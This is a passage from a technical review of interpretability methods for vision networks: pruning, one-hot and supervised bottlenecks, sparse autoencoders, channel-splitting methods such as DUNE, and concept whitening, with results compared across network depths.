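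Both expectations were wrong. Accuracy and the number of detectors stayed about the same through eight rounds of pruning, which left only 16.8% of the weights. Then both fell. With 10% of the weights left, accuracy was one point lower, and it fell faster with further pruning. Detectors for objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than those for simpler concepts. All three networks, trained from different starting weights, showed the same pattern.

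The individual channels changed more than the totals. After Frankle and Bau removed 89% of the weights, nearly 80% of the original detectors still detected some concept, and about 70% of these detected the same one as before. So only a little over half of the original detectors kept their concept. Since the total number of detectors hardly changed until late in the pruning, new detectors must have replaced most of the lost ones.

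Pruning leaves all the channels in place and does not limit how many can be active. A 3×3 filter over 256 input channels has 2,304 weights. If 16.8% of them remain, the filter still has 387, more than enough to combine evidence for cats with evidence for cars. A one-hot constraint limits the activations instead, which discourages such mixing.

Sparse weights favour some directions over others, because rotating the channels would usually turn zero weights into non-zero ones. But the favoured directions are those that need few connections, which may not match concepts people can name. Frankle and Bau removed only individual weights, and note that removing whole filters might have a different effect.

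Pruning can still help an untrained network detect concepts. In *Concept-Monitor* (2023), the researchers pruned networks and reset the remaining weights to their random starting values, and some units detected simple concepts such as colours before any retraining. The choice of which weights to keep apparently preserves part of what the network had learned, but this does not make the pruned network's trained channels clearer than those of an unpruned network.

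### Shorter explanations, ambiguous words

Using few channels per class makes a decision shorter to read, but each channel can still be ambiguous. If each of five channels could represent either of two concepts, their values would have 32 possible explanations. Knowing which classes are similar may rule out many of these, as in the cowbird example, but someone looking at an unfamiliar image may not know which meaning applies. Conversely, a network with 2,048 perfectly clear channels would still be hard to follow if every decision used them all.

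The two aims can conflict, because a smaller layer gives people fewer channels to learn but makes each channel serve more classes. With 200 classes and five channels per class, each channel serves an average of 20 classes in a layer of 50 channels, and 50 classes in a layer of 20. Sharing a channel is harmless if the classes have a real attribute in common, such as a black throat, but encourages the channel to mix concepts if they don't. Researchers could find out which happens by varying the number of channels and measuring each network's Visual Polysemanticity Score and, separately, its accuracy.

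## Wide sparse layers and split channels

If a network stores more features than it has channels (superposition), widening the layer might separate the features better than narrowing it. A sparse autoencoder converts a layer's channel values into a usually larger set of units, only a few of which are active at a time. Other methods split a mixed channel into several cleaner ones that add up to the original.

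### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let **v** be the d channel values that describe an image or one location in it. A sparse autoencoder with ω units computes the units' activations **z** and then reconstructs **v** from them:

**z** = ReLU(W_enc(**v** − **b**))

**v̂** = W_dec **z** + **b**

The first step is the encoder and the second is the decoder. Each column of W_dec is the direction in channel space that belongs to one unit, so the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the active units' directions plus the constants **b**. The ratio ω/d is the expansion factor. Training minimises

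loss = ‖**v** − **v̂**‖² + λ Σ_k z_k

The second term is an L1 penalty, which grows with the size of each activation. Suppose **v** − **b** is a single unit's direction, of length 1, multiplied by a strength s. The best activation is then s − λ/2, or 0 if that is negative. With λ = 0.2, the penalty reduces a strength of 0.05 to 0, but it also shrinks a strength of 1 to 0.9. A TopK autoencoder avoids this shrinkage by keeping the K highest activations and setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of images, so each image has K active units on average.

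In the earlier example, a network stored wheel, leaf and cloud as three directions, 120 degrees apart, in two channels. An autoencoder with three units can assign one unit to each direction, so that each unit represents a single concept, which neither channel did. For a leaf, the encoder turns the channel values −0.5 and 0.87 into 0, 1 and 0.

Researchers usually fit a sparse autoencoder to a network that has already been trained, whereas a one-hot bottleneck is part of the network itself. They judge the autoencoder by R², the share of the variation in the channel values that it reproduces. It needs no class labels, so nothing in its training particularly favours whole classes over parts. But the network was trained without the autoencoder's units, and it may use information that the reconstruction misses.

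### More units in a toy network

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, tested the effect of width inside a network. They generated 512 artificial features, with about eight present at a time, and compressed them into 64 numbers using a fixed random matrix. They then trained a network with one ReLU layer to recover all 512 features. To measure monosemanticity, they presented the features one at a time and counted a unit as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response.

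Wider layers had more monosemantic units. With somewhat more units than features, every feature could have at least one unit of its own. But wider layers need more computation.

Width made monosemantic units possible but did not guarantee them. With 1,024 units, networks trained at different learning rates reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic units. At the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one such unit and five had two. The loss therefore does not distinguish this solution from the mixed ones, just as it does not distinguish between rotations of a plain linear bottleneck.

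Jermyn and colleagues obtained clean units more reliably by starting every unit with a bias of −1. Two random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.125, so eight present features can produce a false reading of around 0.2 for an absent one. A moderately negative bias keeps a unit from responding to such readings. Penalising activations directly worked about as well. Even the cleanest networks kept roughly 64 units that responded to many features.

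### Sparsity without extra width

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* separates the effects of sparsity and width in a real network. The researchers trained autoencoders on a large CLIP vision transformer using ImageNet photos, with about 20 units active per photo. They mainly analysed the class token, a list of numbers that summarises the whole image, so most of their results do not concern single locations.

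They used a Matryoshka version of the BatchTopK autoencoder, in which the first units must also reconstruct the channels without help from the later ones. The first units then tend to learn broad concepts and the later ones more specific concepts. These are the Monosemanticity Scores, based on the similarity of the images that activate a unit, for CLIP's last layer:

| Expansion factor | Units | Best score | Average score | R² |
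|---|---|---|---|---|
| No autoencoder | 768 channels | 0.01 | 0.01 | – |
| 1 | 768 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 2 | 1,536 | 0.91 | 0.20 | 71.6% |
| 4 | 3,072 | 0.89 | 0.23 | 74.1% |
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.93 | 0.22 | 76.0% |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.91 | 0.19 | 77.6% |
| 64 | 49,152 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 78.2% |

The comparison at factor 1 is the most informative because the autoencoder has as many units as the layer has channels. The average score rises from 0.01 to 0.16, and about 90% of the units score higher than the original channels. Making the autoencoder four times as wide adds only another 0.07, and at factor 64 the average is lower than at factor 1, so most of the gain in the average does not depend on extra width. The plain BatchTopK version shows the same pattern, with averages of 0.12 at factor 1 and at most 0.19 at larger factors.

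Width helps more with reconstruction and with very specific units. If 20 of 768 units are active per photo, the average unit is active on about 1,300 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photos, equivalent to 26 classes. With 49,152 units, the average is about 23 photos. However, a unit that is active on only two nearly identical photos can score close to 1, so the perfect best score at factor 64 means little.

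The researchers also varied K, the number of active units:

| K | Best score | Average score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

The paper labels these results as factor 16, but the row for K = 20 matches the results for factor 1. With K = 1, the code is one-hot except that the active unit has a graded value. This setting produced the highest average score but lost more than two thirds of the variation in the channels.

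Some of the improvement over the original channels comes from how zeros affect the score. Rescaling a channel with both positive and negative values to run from 0 to 1 puts a typical photo near 0.5. Suppose a channel has an activation of 1 on ten parrot photos and 0.5 on 990 other photos. If each pair of parrot photos has a similarity of 0.9 and all other pairs have a similarity of 0.01, the channel scores only about 0.01. Setting the 990 lower activations to zero raises the score to 0.9, although the ten strongest photos are the same.

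A unit that responds only to parrots is more specific than one that responds to everything, but the original channels' low scores do not show that their strongest responses are equally mixed. Bağcı and colleagues compared only the images that most activate each unit in DINOv2. The original channels scored 36 for coherence, while TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka autoencoders with an expansion factor of 8 scored 48 to 52. This improvement is much less dramatic than a rise from 0.01 to 0.16.

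The CLIP experiments show that sparsity can help without widening the layer. They did not include autoencoders with fewer units than channels, so they do not show whether a layer of 50 units would do equally well.

### Lost information and too many active units

An R² of 67–78% leaves a considerable part of the channel values unexplained. To see whether the missing part matters, Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's final activations with reconstructions and measured the accuracy on ImageNet:

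| Method | Coherence score | R² | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original channels | 36.2 | 100% | 84.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 19.3 | 47.8% | 77.6% |
| TopK | 47.6 | 88.6% | 82.2% |
| BatchTopK | 50.6 | 89.2% | 82.1% |
| Matryoshka | 52.1 | 88.7% | 82.1% |
| Matching pursuit | 56.9 | 90.3% | 82.9% |
| JumpReLU | 22.6 | 99.97% | 84.3% |

Matching pursuit chooses units one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left unexplained. JumpReLU sets activations below a learned threshold to zero. It kept the accuracy, but its units were less coherent than the original channels. The autoencoders with clearly cleaner units lost 1.4 to 2.2 points, about as much as many one-hot bottlenecks lost on street scenes. This comparison is rough because the tasks and scores differ and the later layers of the street-scene networks had adapted to their bottlenecks.

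An autoencoder can also have far more active units than a person can inspect. Alshami and colleagues counted them in three classifiers that use autoencoder units as concepts:

| Classifier | Units | Active on at least one photo | Active per photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| DN-CBM | 6,144 | 1,257–1,260 | 615–616 |
| MSAE-RW | 6,144 | 2,765–4,281 | 256 |
| CFM | 8,192 | 6,233–6,545 | 85–95 |

DN-CBM uses about half of its working units for every photo. These 615 active units are not many fewer than the 768 numbers in the CLIP representation they replace. DN-CBM relies on an L1 penalty, which does not fix the number of active units. The other two, both Matryoshka autoencoders, use forms of TopK and had the lowest Visual Polysemanticity Scores of the five classifiers tested. On most image collections, removing a few of the most influential units sharply reduced the classifiers' accuracy, so a prediction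 may depend mainly on a few units even if hundreds are active.

A wide layer might also contain many copies of the same concept. In the CLIP study, the researchers found the 16 photos that most activated each unit in an autoencoder with 12,288 units, then compared these photos for every pair of units. Only about 16,000 of the 75 million pairs shared any photo. Alshami and colleagues instead measured how much the decoder directions overlap and found little redundancy. But their score averages over all other units, so in an autoencoder with 6,144 units, an exact duplicate lowers a unit's score by just 0.00016.

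### Concepts with several dimensions

A single unit's activation can rise or fall, but the unit cannot also represent a wheel's angle or which part of an arch is at a given location. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun therefore give each concept a block of units. Their method keeps the blocks with the longest activation vectors and switches off the rest. For example, a block with activations of 3 and 4 has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so it ranks above a block with activations of 4.5 and 0. An ordinary TopK autoencoder with K = 1 would instead keep the unit with activation 4.5.

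In the vision transformer DINOv3, one block responds to arches in viaducts and churches. Its values change smoothly from the bottom of an arch to the top. An ordinary autoencoder tends to divide such a continuous range among many units, each covering a small part. Someone inspecting these units one by one might find them all clean and still miss that they belong together.

Fel and colleagues trained about 32,000 blocks and estimated how many dimensions each effectively uses. Most used two to four, although a block could have up to 16. The method may encourage blocks to use several dimensions, because it adds no penalty for using more units in a block that is already active. A block could also combine two unrelated concepts. But if the lack of a penalty were the main explanation, blocks would probably use more of the available dimensions.

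If the estimate is right, many concepts need a small group of channels rather than one. A one-hot bottleneck could assign one channel to all arches, but it would then discard the position within the arch. It could instead use separate channels for different parts of the arch, but each channel would then match the label "arch" less well.

### Combining autoencoders with bottlenecks

Autoencoder units can be hard to name, and a clearly named unit may have little influence on the network's output. In the CLIP study, researchers tested this influence with LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP. They gave it a white image, set one unit to a high value and asked for a one-word description. The average similarity between the answer and the unit's most activating photos rose from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, correct class names scored 0.283 and random names 0.185.

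In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues examined all 65,536 units of a similar autoencoder. Only 19% were above average both in how well a name fitted them and in how strongly they steered LLaVA towards that name. Because the cut-offs are averages, the other 81% are not necessarily useless. If the two properties were unrelated and half the units were above average on each, one would expect 25% to be above average on both. The autoencoder covered 96% of the 1,197 Broden concepts but only 73% of a list of 4,729 concepts related to ImageNet.

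They therefore keep the best 30,000 units and add a supervised bottleneck for concepts on a user's list that these units lack. CLIP estimates which of the concepts appear in each photo, so people do not have to label them. The new units learn to match these estimates and to repair the reconstruction. Another loss encodes the reconstruction again and checks that it still contains the right concepts. These are the average scores with LLaVA:

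| Units | Fit of the name | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| All original units | 0.154 | 0.198 |
| Discarded units | 0.084 | 0.144 |
| Retained units | 0.238 | 0.263 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 |
| Retained and new units together | 0.244 | 0.261 |

Almost all of the improvement comes from discarding weak units, since the retained units alone score 0.238 and 0.263. The bottleneck mainly helps by supplying the missing concepts and repairing the reconstruction, which these averages do not measure.

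De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, use an autoencoder only to find concepts for a new bottleneck:

1. They train an autoencoder on the features of a finished classifier, with an expansion factor of at most 4, and remove units that are almost never active.
2. GPT-4.1 sees ten photos that activate a unit and ten that do not, and proposes a name. Units with nearly identical names become one concept.
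3. GPT-4.1 marks each concept as present or absent in about 1,000 photos.
4. A new layer learns to predict these labels from the classifier's features, and a sparse linear classifier predicts the class from the layer's outputs.

They train a new layer because the name of an autoencoder unit is only a hypothesis about what the unit detects. To compare classifiers fairly, they count how many concepts account for 95% of the total contributions to a class score. If four concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.8 and 0.2, the count is three. With an average count of five, they obtained these accuracies:

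| Images | Concepts in the new bottleneck | Original network | New bottleneck | DN-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (CUB) | 278 | 76.7% | 73.7% | 48.1% |
| Skin lesions | 73 | 79.4% | 72.8% | 43.9% |
| ImageNet | 2,648 | 76.2% | 72.2% | 60.2% |

The new bottleneck loses three to seven points. DN-CBM loses much more when it is limited to few concepts, although it also starts from a different network, CLIP. For skin lesions, searching through a sparse autoencoder produces a narrow layer of 73 concepts, which replaces ResNet-50's 2,048 channels. For ImageNet, the bottleneck is wider than the original layer.

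Leakage remains a problem because the new layer passes on real-valued scores. On the bird photos, the extracted concepts gave higher accuracy than random words when three to five concepts accounted for a decision. With ten or more, random words worked about as well. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the number of concepts does not eliminate leakage.

### Splitting a channel between two classes

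Hesse and colleagues separate mixed channels without changing the network's output. They start with channels that matter for at least two classes and calculate how much each channel in the previous layer contributes to each of these channels. The contributions should be similar for two classes if the channel detects the same thing in both, such as fur on two dog breeds, and should differ if it detects unrelated things. They treat a channel as mixed if the cosine similarity between the average contributions for two classes is below 0.5. For the ResNet-50 channel that responds to digital clocks and cauliflower, the similarity was 0.47.

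They then replace the channel with three new ones in an additional layer:

1. The first new channel keeps the original weights, except those from inputs that mainly serve the second class.
2. The second keeps the original weights, except those from inputs that mainly serve the first class.
3. The third, the residual channel, keeps only the weights from inputs that serve neither class in particular.
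4. The next layer adds the first two channels and subtracts the third, which restores the original value.

The subtraction is necessary because both new channels contain the shared weights. If A and B are the weights specific to each class and C the shared ones, then (A + C) + (B + C) − C = A + B + C. Suppose the clock and cauliflower channel has four inputs. On a clock, their values are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and on a cauliflower 0, 0, 1.5 and 1:

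| Channel | Weight for digits | Weight for frame | Weight for florets | Weight for contrast | Value on clock | Value on cauliflower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| First new channel | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Second new channel | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Residual | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In both cases, adding the first two new channels and subtracting the residual gives the original value of 4. The ReLU has to come after this calculation, because applying it to each new channel first could change the result.

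Across all the mixed channels found in ResNet-50's penultimate layer, the matching new channel reached 114% of the original activation on images of the first class and 125% on images of the second. The other new channel stayed at −9% and −21%, and the residual was close to zero. The split therefore works well for the two chosen classes.

These tests cover only two concepts per channel. Hesse and colleagues expect that repeating the procedure would separate more concepts, but did not test this. Because the method depends on class labels, it cannot find a channel that mixes two concepts within the same class, and it might split a wheel detector if cars and bicycles activate it through different inputs.

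### Splitting without labels

DUNE, by Bağcı and colleagues, can split a channel into more than two parts and doesn't need class labels or a residual channel. For each channel, it collects the image locations or tokens with the highest activations. At each one, it calculates the contribution w_j q_j of every input j, where w_j is the channel's weight for that input and q_j is the input's value. DUNE scales each resulting vector of contributions to length 1, then groups similar vectors with a clustering method that determines the number of groups automatically. Each group becomes a subunit.

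If an input contributes clearly more to one group than to the others, its whole weight goes to that group's subunit. If a few groups stand out, their subunits share the weight equally. If none stand out, all the subunits share it. In the clock and cauliflower example, the contrast weight of 1 is split into two weights of 0.5. The clock subunit then has a value of 3.5 on the clock and 0.5 on the cauliflower, and the other subunit has the reverse. Their values sum to 4 on both images. DUNE also divides the channel's constant among its subunits, so for every input, the subunits' values sum to the channel's original value before the activation function.

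DINOv2's accuracy stayed at 84.3%, as it must by construction. The coherence score rose from 36 for the original channels to 65, compared with 57 for the best autoencoder. Another test describes each unit with a single concept and measures how well that concept predicts the unit's activation across all images, including weak activations. DUNE scored 34.1, the best autoencoder 33.0 and the original channels 10.5. DUNE's advantage over the best autoencoder is small on this test, but DUNE has no reconstruction error.

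The subunits were also fairly stable across repeated runs on the same data, with an average similarity of 92%, compared with 87% for an autoencoder designed for stability. Bağcı and colleagues also suppressed subunits to remove an object, such as a cake, from an image caption. At several levels of removal, this left more of the other objects in the caption than autoencoders did.

DUNE does not make the code sparse. Its subunits can all be active at once, with positive or negative values, so a person has more numbers to read than before the split. Because DUNE splits each channel separately, subunits from different channels can represent the same concept. So far, it works only for linear layers and 1×1 convolutions.

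Splitting a channel into subunits shows where a mixed signal comes from and lets a person change one part of it, but later layers still receive only the sum of the subunits. In the example, they get a value of 4 for both the clock and the cauliflower and have to use other channels to tell them apart.

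## The same methods at early and late layers

Most of the results so far come from the middle or the end of a network. When Losch and colleagues put a one-hot bottleneck near the start of PSPNet, the segmentation mIoU fell by at least 4.3 points, and the channels matched concepts no better than the original ones. Losch and colleagues suggest that early layers may need distributed representations. But the one-hot code may instead be too small, the label sets may lack the concepts that early layers detect, or the rest of the network may adapt poorly to an early bottleneck.

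### What ordinary networks detect at each depth

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorted the channels of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes by what they respond to. They counted only channels for which people accepted a human-written description:

| Layer | Channels | Described | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
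|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

Colours make up 63% of the described channels in the first layer and 6% in the last, while objects rise from 4% to 59%. Many early channels are meaningful too, since people could describe 59% of them, compared with 76% in the last layer.

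In VGG-16, a deeper network, objects appear even closer to the end. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports that channels in the last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object and 22 kinds of part, while channels two layers earlier matched 28 kinds of object and 25 kinds of part. Vision transformers follow a similar order. *VisualScratchpad* (2026) applied sparse autoencoders to six layers of a 24-layer CLIP network and found colours, simple textures and positions in early layers, objects in middle layers and whole scenes in late layers, although the evidence consists of example images.

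The training task, as well as depth, influences which concepts the channels detect. Bau and colleagues also examined AlexNets trained without labels, for example by solving image puzzles. Even in the last convolutional layer, these networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors.

### Early bottlenecks on street scenes

ResNet-101, on which both street-scene networks are based, consists mainly of 33 blocks of layers. The early bottleneck follows the 7th block, where there are 512 channels, and the middle one follows the 30th. The "middle" layer is therefore close to the end of ResNet-101, and most of the computation takes place between the early and the middle bottleneck. These are the segmentation mIoUs that Losch and colleagues measured:

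| Network | Bottleneck | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (77.6% without) | Supervised, 70 channels | 76.4% | 77.4% | 74.7% |
| PSPNet | One-hot, 2×50 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 75.6% |
| PSPNet | One-hot, 4×50 | 73.3% | – | – |
| MS-OCRNet (79.6% without) | Supervised, 70 channels | 78.2% | 77.8% | 77.3% |
| MS-OCRNet | One-hot, 2×50 | 76.0% | 77.3% | 78.0% |
| MS-OCRNet | One-hot, 4×50 | 77.4% | – | – |

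The 2×50 one-hot bottleneck lost the most accuracy at the early layer in both networks. The supervised bottleneck did not, and in MS-OCRNet it lost the least there. Cutting 512 channels to 70 is therefore not a serious problem as long as the 70 channels pass on graded values.

Placing the bottleneck at the early layer also lowered MS-OCRNet's score less than PSPNet's. With four groups and 48 active channels, MS-OCRNet lost 2.2 points, about as much as with a one-hot bottleneck at the middle layer. PSPNet lost 4.3 points with 60 active channels. A shortcut around the bottleneck is unlikely to explain MS-OCRNet's smaller loss, because the network computes its rough segmentation from layers after the early bottleneck. Losch and colleagues note this exception but do not explain it. With one score per setting, some of the difference could be chance.

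At the early layer, only the supervised bottleneck raised the AUiC above that of the original channels. The one-hot bottleneck that Losch and colleagues scored there was the 2×50 version, in which two channels are active at each location. Having two active channels does not by itself explain the poor match with concepts, because the late 2×10 bottleneck also has two and reached an AUiC of about 0.6. Despite the poor match, the early one-hot channels had a stability of 0.938, as expected from their design.

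Losch and colleagues conclude that it is intrinsically difficult to align single channels with concepts in early layers, and that this "could imply a necessity for distributed representations". Their conjecture could mean that early locations contain several independent features at once, each of which could have its own channel, or, more strongly, that each feature has to be spread over many channels that nobody can separate. A strictly one-hot code would fail in both cases, but only the second rules out one channel per concept.

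### Whether the code is too small

A late bottleneck can pass on little more than the class of each location, but an early one has to pass on the features that later layers use to compute the class, such as edge orientation and colour. As with the coloured shapes, a single one-hot group would need a channel for every combination of features, while parallel groups could each represent one feature.

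In the sweep over bottleneck sizes with smaller training batches, adding groups helped most at the early layer. PSPNet scored 61.8% with a single group of 50 channels and 68.7% with three groups of 20, compared with 76.2% without a bottleneck. The change to three groups added only 10 channels but raised the number of possible states from 50 to 8,000. In the main experiments, increasing the number of 50-channel groups from two to four added 1.6 points in PSPNet and 1.4 in MS-OCRNet.

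These results support the weak reading of the conjecture, but size cannot fully explain them. The sweep also included four groups of 50, yet Losch and colleagues report the highest early-layer scores with three groups. As with the late bottlenecks, training must have failed to use the extra capacity well.

### Whether the network fails to adapt

With an early bottleneck, 26 of the 33 blocks have to adapt to new inputs, compared with three after a middle bottleneck. The supervised bottleneck is a control for this, because it leaves the same blocks to retrain. PSPNet lost only 1.2 points with it, so 2,975 street scenes are enough to retrain that much of the network.

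However, the later layers may have more difficulty adapting to one-hot inputs, because the one-hot code kept changing while they were learning to use it, whereas the supervised bottleneck gave them fixed channels.

The effect of batch size hints that training matters. Reducing the batch size from 16 to 4 lowered the score of PSPNet without a bottleneck by 1.4 points. If 68.7% was the best early score in the sweep, as the description implies, the same change lowered the score of the early 4×50 bottleneck by at least 4.6 points. At the middle and late layers, however, bottlenecks came close to the 76.2% baseline even with small batches.

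The early code also remained less strictly one-hot. After annealing, replacing softmax with argmax lowered PSPNet's score by 1.9 points for the early 2×50 bottleneck and by 1.4 for the 4×50 version, compared with 0.3 for the 2×50 bottleneck at the middle layer. Later layers apparently still relied on some of the graded values, and a longer or slower annealing schedule might have ended this reliance.

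The frozen layers before the bottleneck could also be an obstacle. Because these seven blocks were trained for an ordinary network, a 1×1 convolution may not be able to sort their features into a few dozen groups. If Losch and colleagues had trained these blocks too, the features might have been easier to sort.

Features in vision transformers can move between layers during training. In *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders at different layers and stages of training. To follow a unit, they looked for the layer where its pattern of activations across images was easiest to find again. This layer often changed early in training, more often towards the input than the output. Features in deeper layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers.

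These results suggest that the network's design does not fix the layer where a feature becomes readable. They don't show that an early bottleneck would attract features, because the transformers had no bottleneck. Järve and colleagues analysed only the class token, which starts out the same for every image and may contain little information about the image in the first layers.

### Whether the label sets lack early concepts

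The 19 street classes and the 40 parts include no edges, corners or curves. Broden has colours and textures, but its texture labels apply to whole images, so a channel that responds to one striped patch in an image labelled "striped" would get a low score. Missing labels are also why people rejected most of the names that Network Dissection gave to AlexNet's first-layer channels.

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes a related problem with example images. In early layers, an autoencoder unit often responds to only a few patches in an image, sometimes just one, so the images that activate it most can appear to have nothing in common. When the researchers also showed the patches, early units were consistently interpretable.

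They then mixed autoencoder units with original channels and rated 640 examples per layer without knowing which was which. Sixteen people with no background in the field also rated units. Both groups found the autoencoder units easier to interpret than the original channels at every layer. Ratings were generally higher in early and late layers than in the middle, where some units responded to things like the space between two objects. So the early layers of these transformers were not especially hard to understand once people looked at the right part of the image.

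Missing labels can explain a low AUiC, but not the loss of segmentation accuracy, which does not depend on concept labels. They may not fully explain the low AUiC either. If the early one-hot channels had become clean colour detectors, they should have scored better on Broden, but Losch and colleagues found an improvement only for the supervised bottleneck. Perhaps having a separate channel for each colour does not help the network segment street classes, or the channels represent mixtures of colour, brightness and edges.

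### Separating early features with more units

If early features had to be distributed in the strong sense, no method could give each of them its own unit. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, tested sparse autoencoders on five early layers of this network, using two to eight times as many units as each layer has channels. Earlier researchers had found channels that each respond to curves of one orientation, but had found none for some orientations.

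Gorton tested the autoencoder units on synthetic curves of many orientations and radii. Some units closely matched the known curve channels, and others responded to orientations that had no dedicated channel. So the network already represented these curves, but only as combinations of channels.

The autoencoders also separated mixed channels. One channel responds to curves in two very different orientations. Its three most important autoencoder units were two clean curve detectors and another double-curve detector. Gorton suspected the double-curve unit was an autoencoder error and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the double-curve unit's highest activation fell and those of the two clean units rose. Another channel, which responds to boundaries with fur on one side, split into a general boundary detector and one specific to fur.

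Gorton calls the study a very early report and offers examples rather than a systematic evaluation. In the two deepest of the five layers, the autoencoders covered only one of several parallel branches. A later experiment on the full layer showed that many features span several branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch studied. Single-branch autoencoders may therefore miss features. Gorton does not report how well InceptionV1 classifies images from the reconstructed activations, so it is unclear how much information the autoencoders lose.

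The 2025 transformer study found similar units. In the second layer of a vision transformer, each curve detector responds to a specific angle, and together the detectors cover all angles. A unit in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners, but only if the whole corner lies within one patch. Other early units respond to a particular row, column or patch whatever the image shows. These position detectors could never match a concept in Broden, but a person can easily describe them.

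The study also measured how large an autoencoder each layer needs to keep the reconstruction error below 15%. Deeper layers generally needed more units or more active units per token, except for the last two layers. Early layers were therefore easier to represent sparsely, the opposite of what the one-hot bottlenecks suggest. However, an autoencoder has to reproduce everything in the layer, while a late bottleneck can drop information not needed for the 19 street classes.

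Autoencoders with only as many units as channels already produced clean units halfway through CLIP. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, the best unit in a Matryoshka autoencoder of this size had a Monosemanticity Score of 0.84 after layer 11 and 0.83 after layer 22. The original channels scored at most 0.01 at both depths. This comparison covers only the best unit in each layer and does not include the first layers.

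### Naming an early channel after a late concept

A supervised bottleneck can raise the AUiC at an early layer, but its channels may detect less than their names suggest. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) shows what a network uses to represent an object before the network can recognise it. The method replaces a batch normalisation layer, which rescales each channel to a standard mean and spread. Bau and colleagues had found fewer concept detectors in a network with batch normalisation, and suspected that batch normalisation makes it easier for training to rotate the channels away from concepts. Concept whitening instead chooses a rotation that aligns the channels with concepts.

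For a list of channel values **z** with mean **μ** and covariance matrix Σ, the layer first computes

ψ(**z**) = W(**z** − **μ**), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹

The resulting channels are uncorrelated and all have a variance of 1, and they keep these properties under any rotation. The method then looks for perpendicular directions **q**₁, …, **q**_k, one for each named concept, that maximise

Σ_j (average of **q**_j · ψ(**z**) over example images of concept j)

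The example images need only one label each, so nobody has to mark pixels. Training alternates between the network's ordinary task and this alignment.

Chen and colleagues used a ResNet18 trained on photos of places. At the 16th layer, the ten photos with the highest values on each of the airplane, bedroom and person axes all showed the right concept. At the second layer, the top photos on the airplane axis had white or grey objects on a blue background. Those on the bedroom axis tended to have warm colours, and those on the person axis tended to have dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light.

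Applying the method at different depths also showed how a single photo's rank on each concept axis changed through the network. At early layers, a photo of a blue bed ranked higher on the airplane axis than on the bed axis, but at deeper layers the order reversed. A photo of a sunset first ranked high on the bedroom axis because of its warm colours, then fell on that axis and rose on the airplane axis at deeper layers.

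Replacing a layer with concept whitening changed accuracy by less than one point in four networks, and the depth of the layer made little difference. This is less surprising than it would be for a bottleneck, because concept whitening keeps all the channels and their graded values. Information about airplanes that does not fit on the airplane axis can remain on the other axes. The interpretations of early layers are somewhat fragile. When Chen and colleagues changed how they reduced each activation map to a single number, the top photos often had different features in common.

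The experiment nevertheless suggests that a channel in an early supervised bottleneck may not detect the concept it was trained on. For example, a channel placed after seven blocks and trained on car wheels may respond to any dark, round patch. It can raise the AUiC because it overlaps with real wheels more than an untrained channel does, but it would be wrong to call it a wheel detector.

### The likeliest explanation and a missing experiment

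The loss of accuracy probably has two causes. Early locations contain several features that later layers need at once, but a one-hot group can pass on only one choice. The better results with parallel groups support this explanation. The sensitivity to batch size suggests that training difficulties are the second cause. The poor match with concepts is easier to explain, because most of the labelled concepts do not yet exist as separate features at an early layer, and many features that do exist have no label. The curve detectors are evidence against the strong reading of the conjecture, at least for some early features.

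None of these studies varied depth, code size and training separately in the same network. To test these factors directly, researchers could insert a wide layer at the early and the middle position of PSPNet and allow 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 active channels per location. They would train each version several times, both with the preceding layers frozen and with all layers free to adapt. They could score the channels on the street classes and on synthetic edges, curves and colours, which a computer can label exactly.

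If the code is too small, the early loss should shrink as more channels become active, even with frozen layers. If the frozen layers are the obstacle, training them should help even with one active channel. If early features have to be distributed, the channels should match the synthetic edges and curves poorly no matter how many channels are active.
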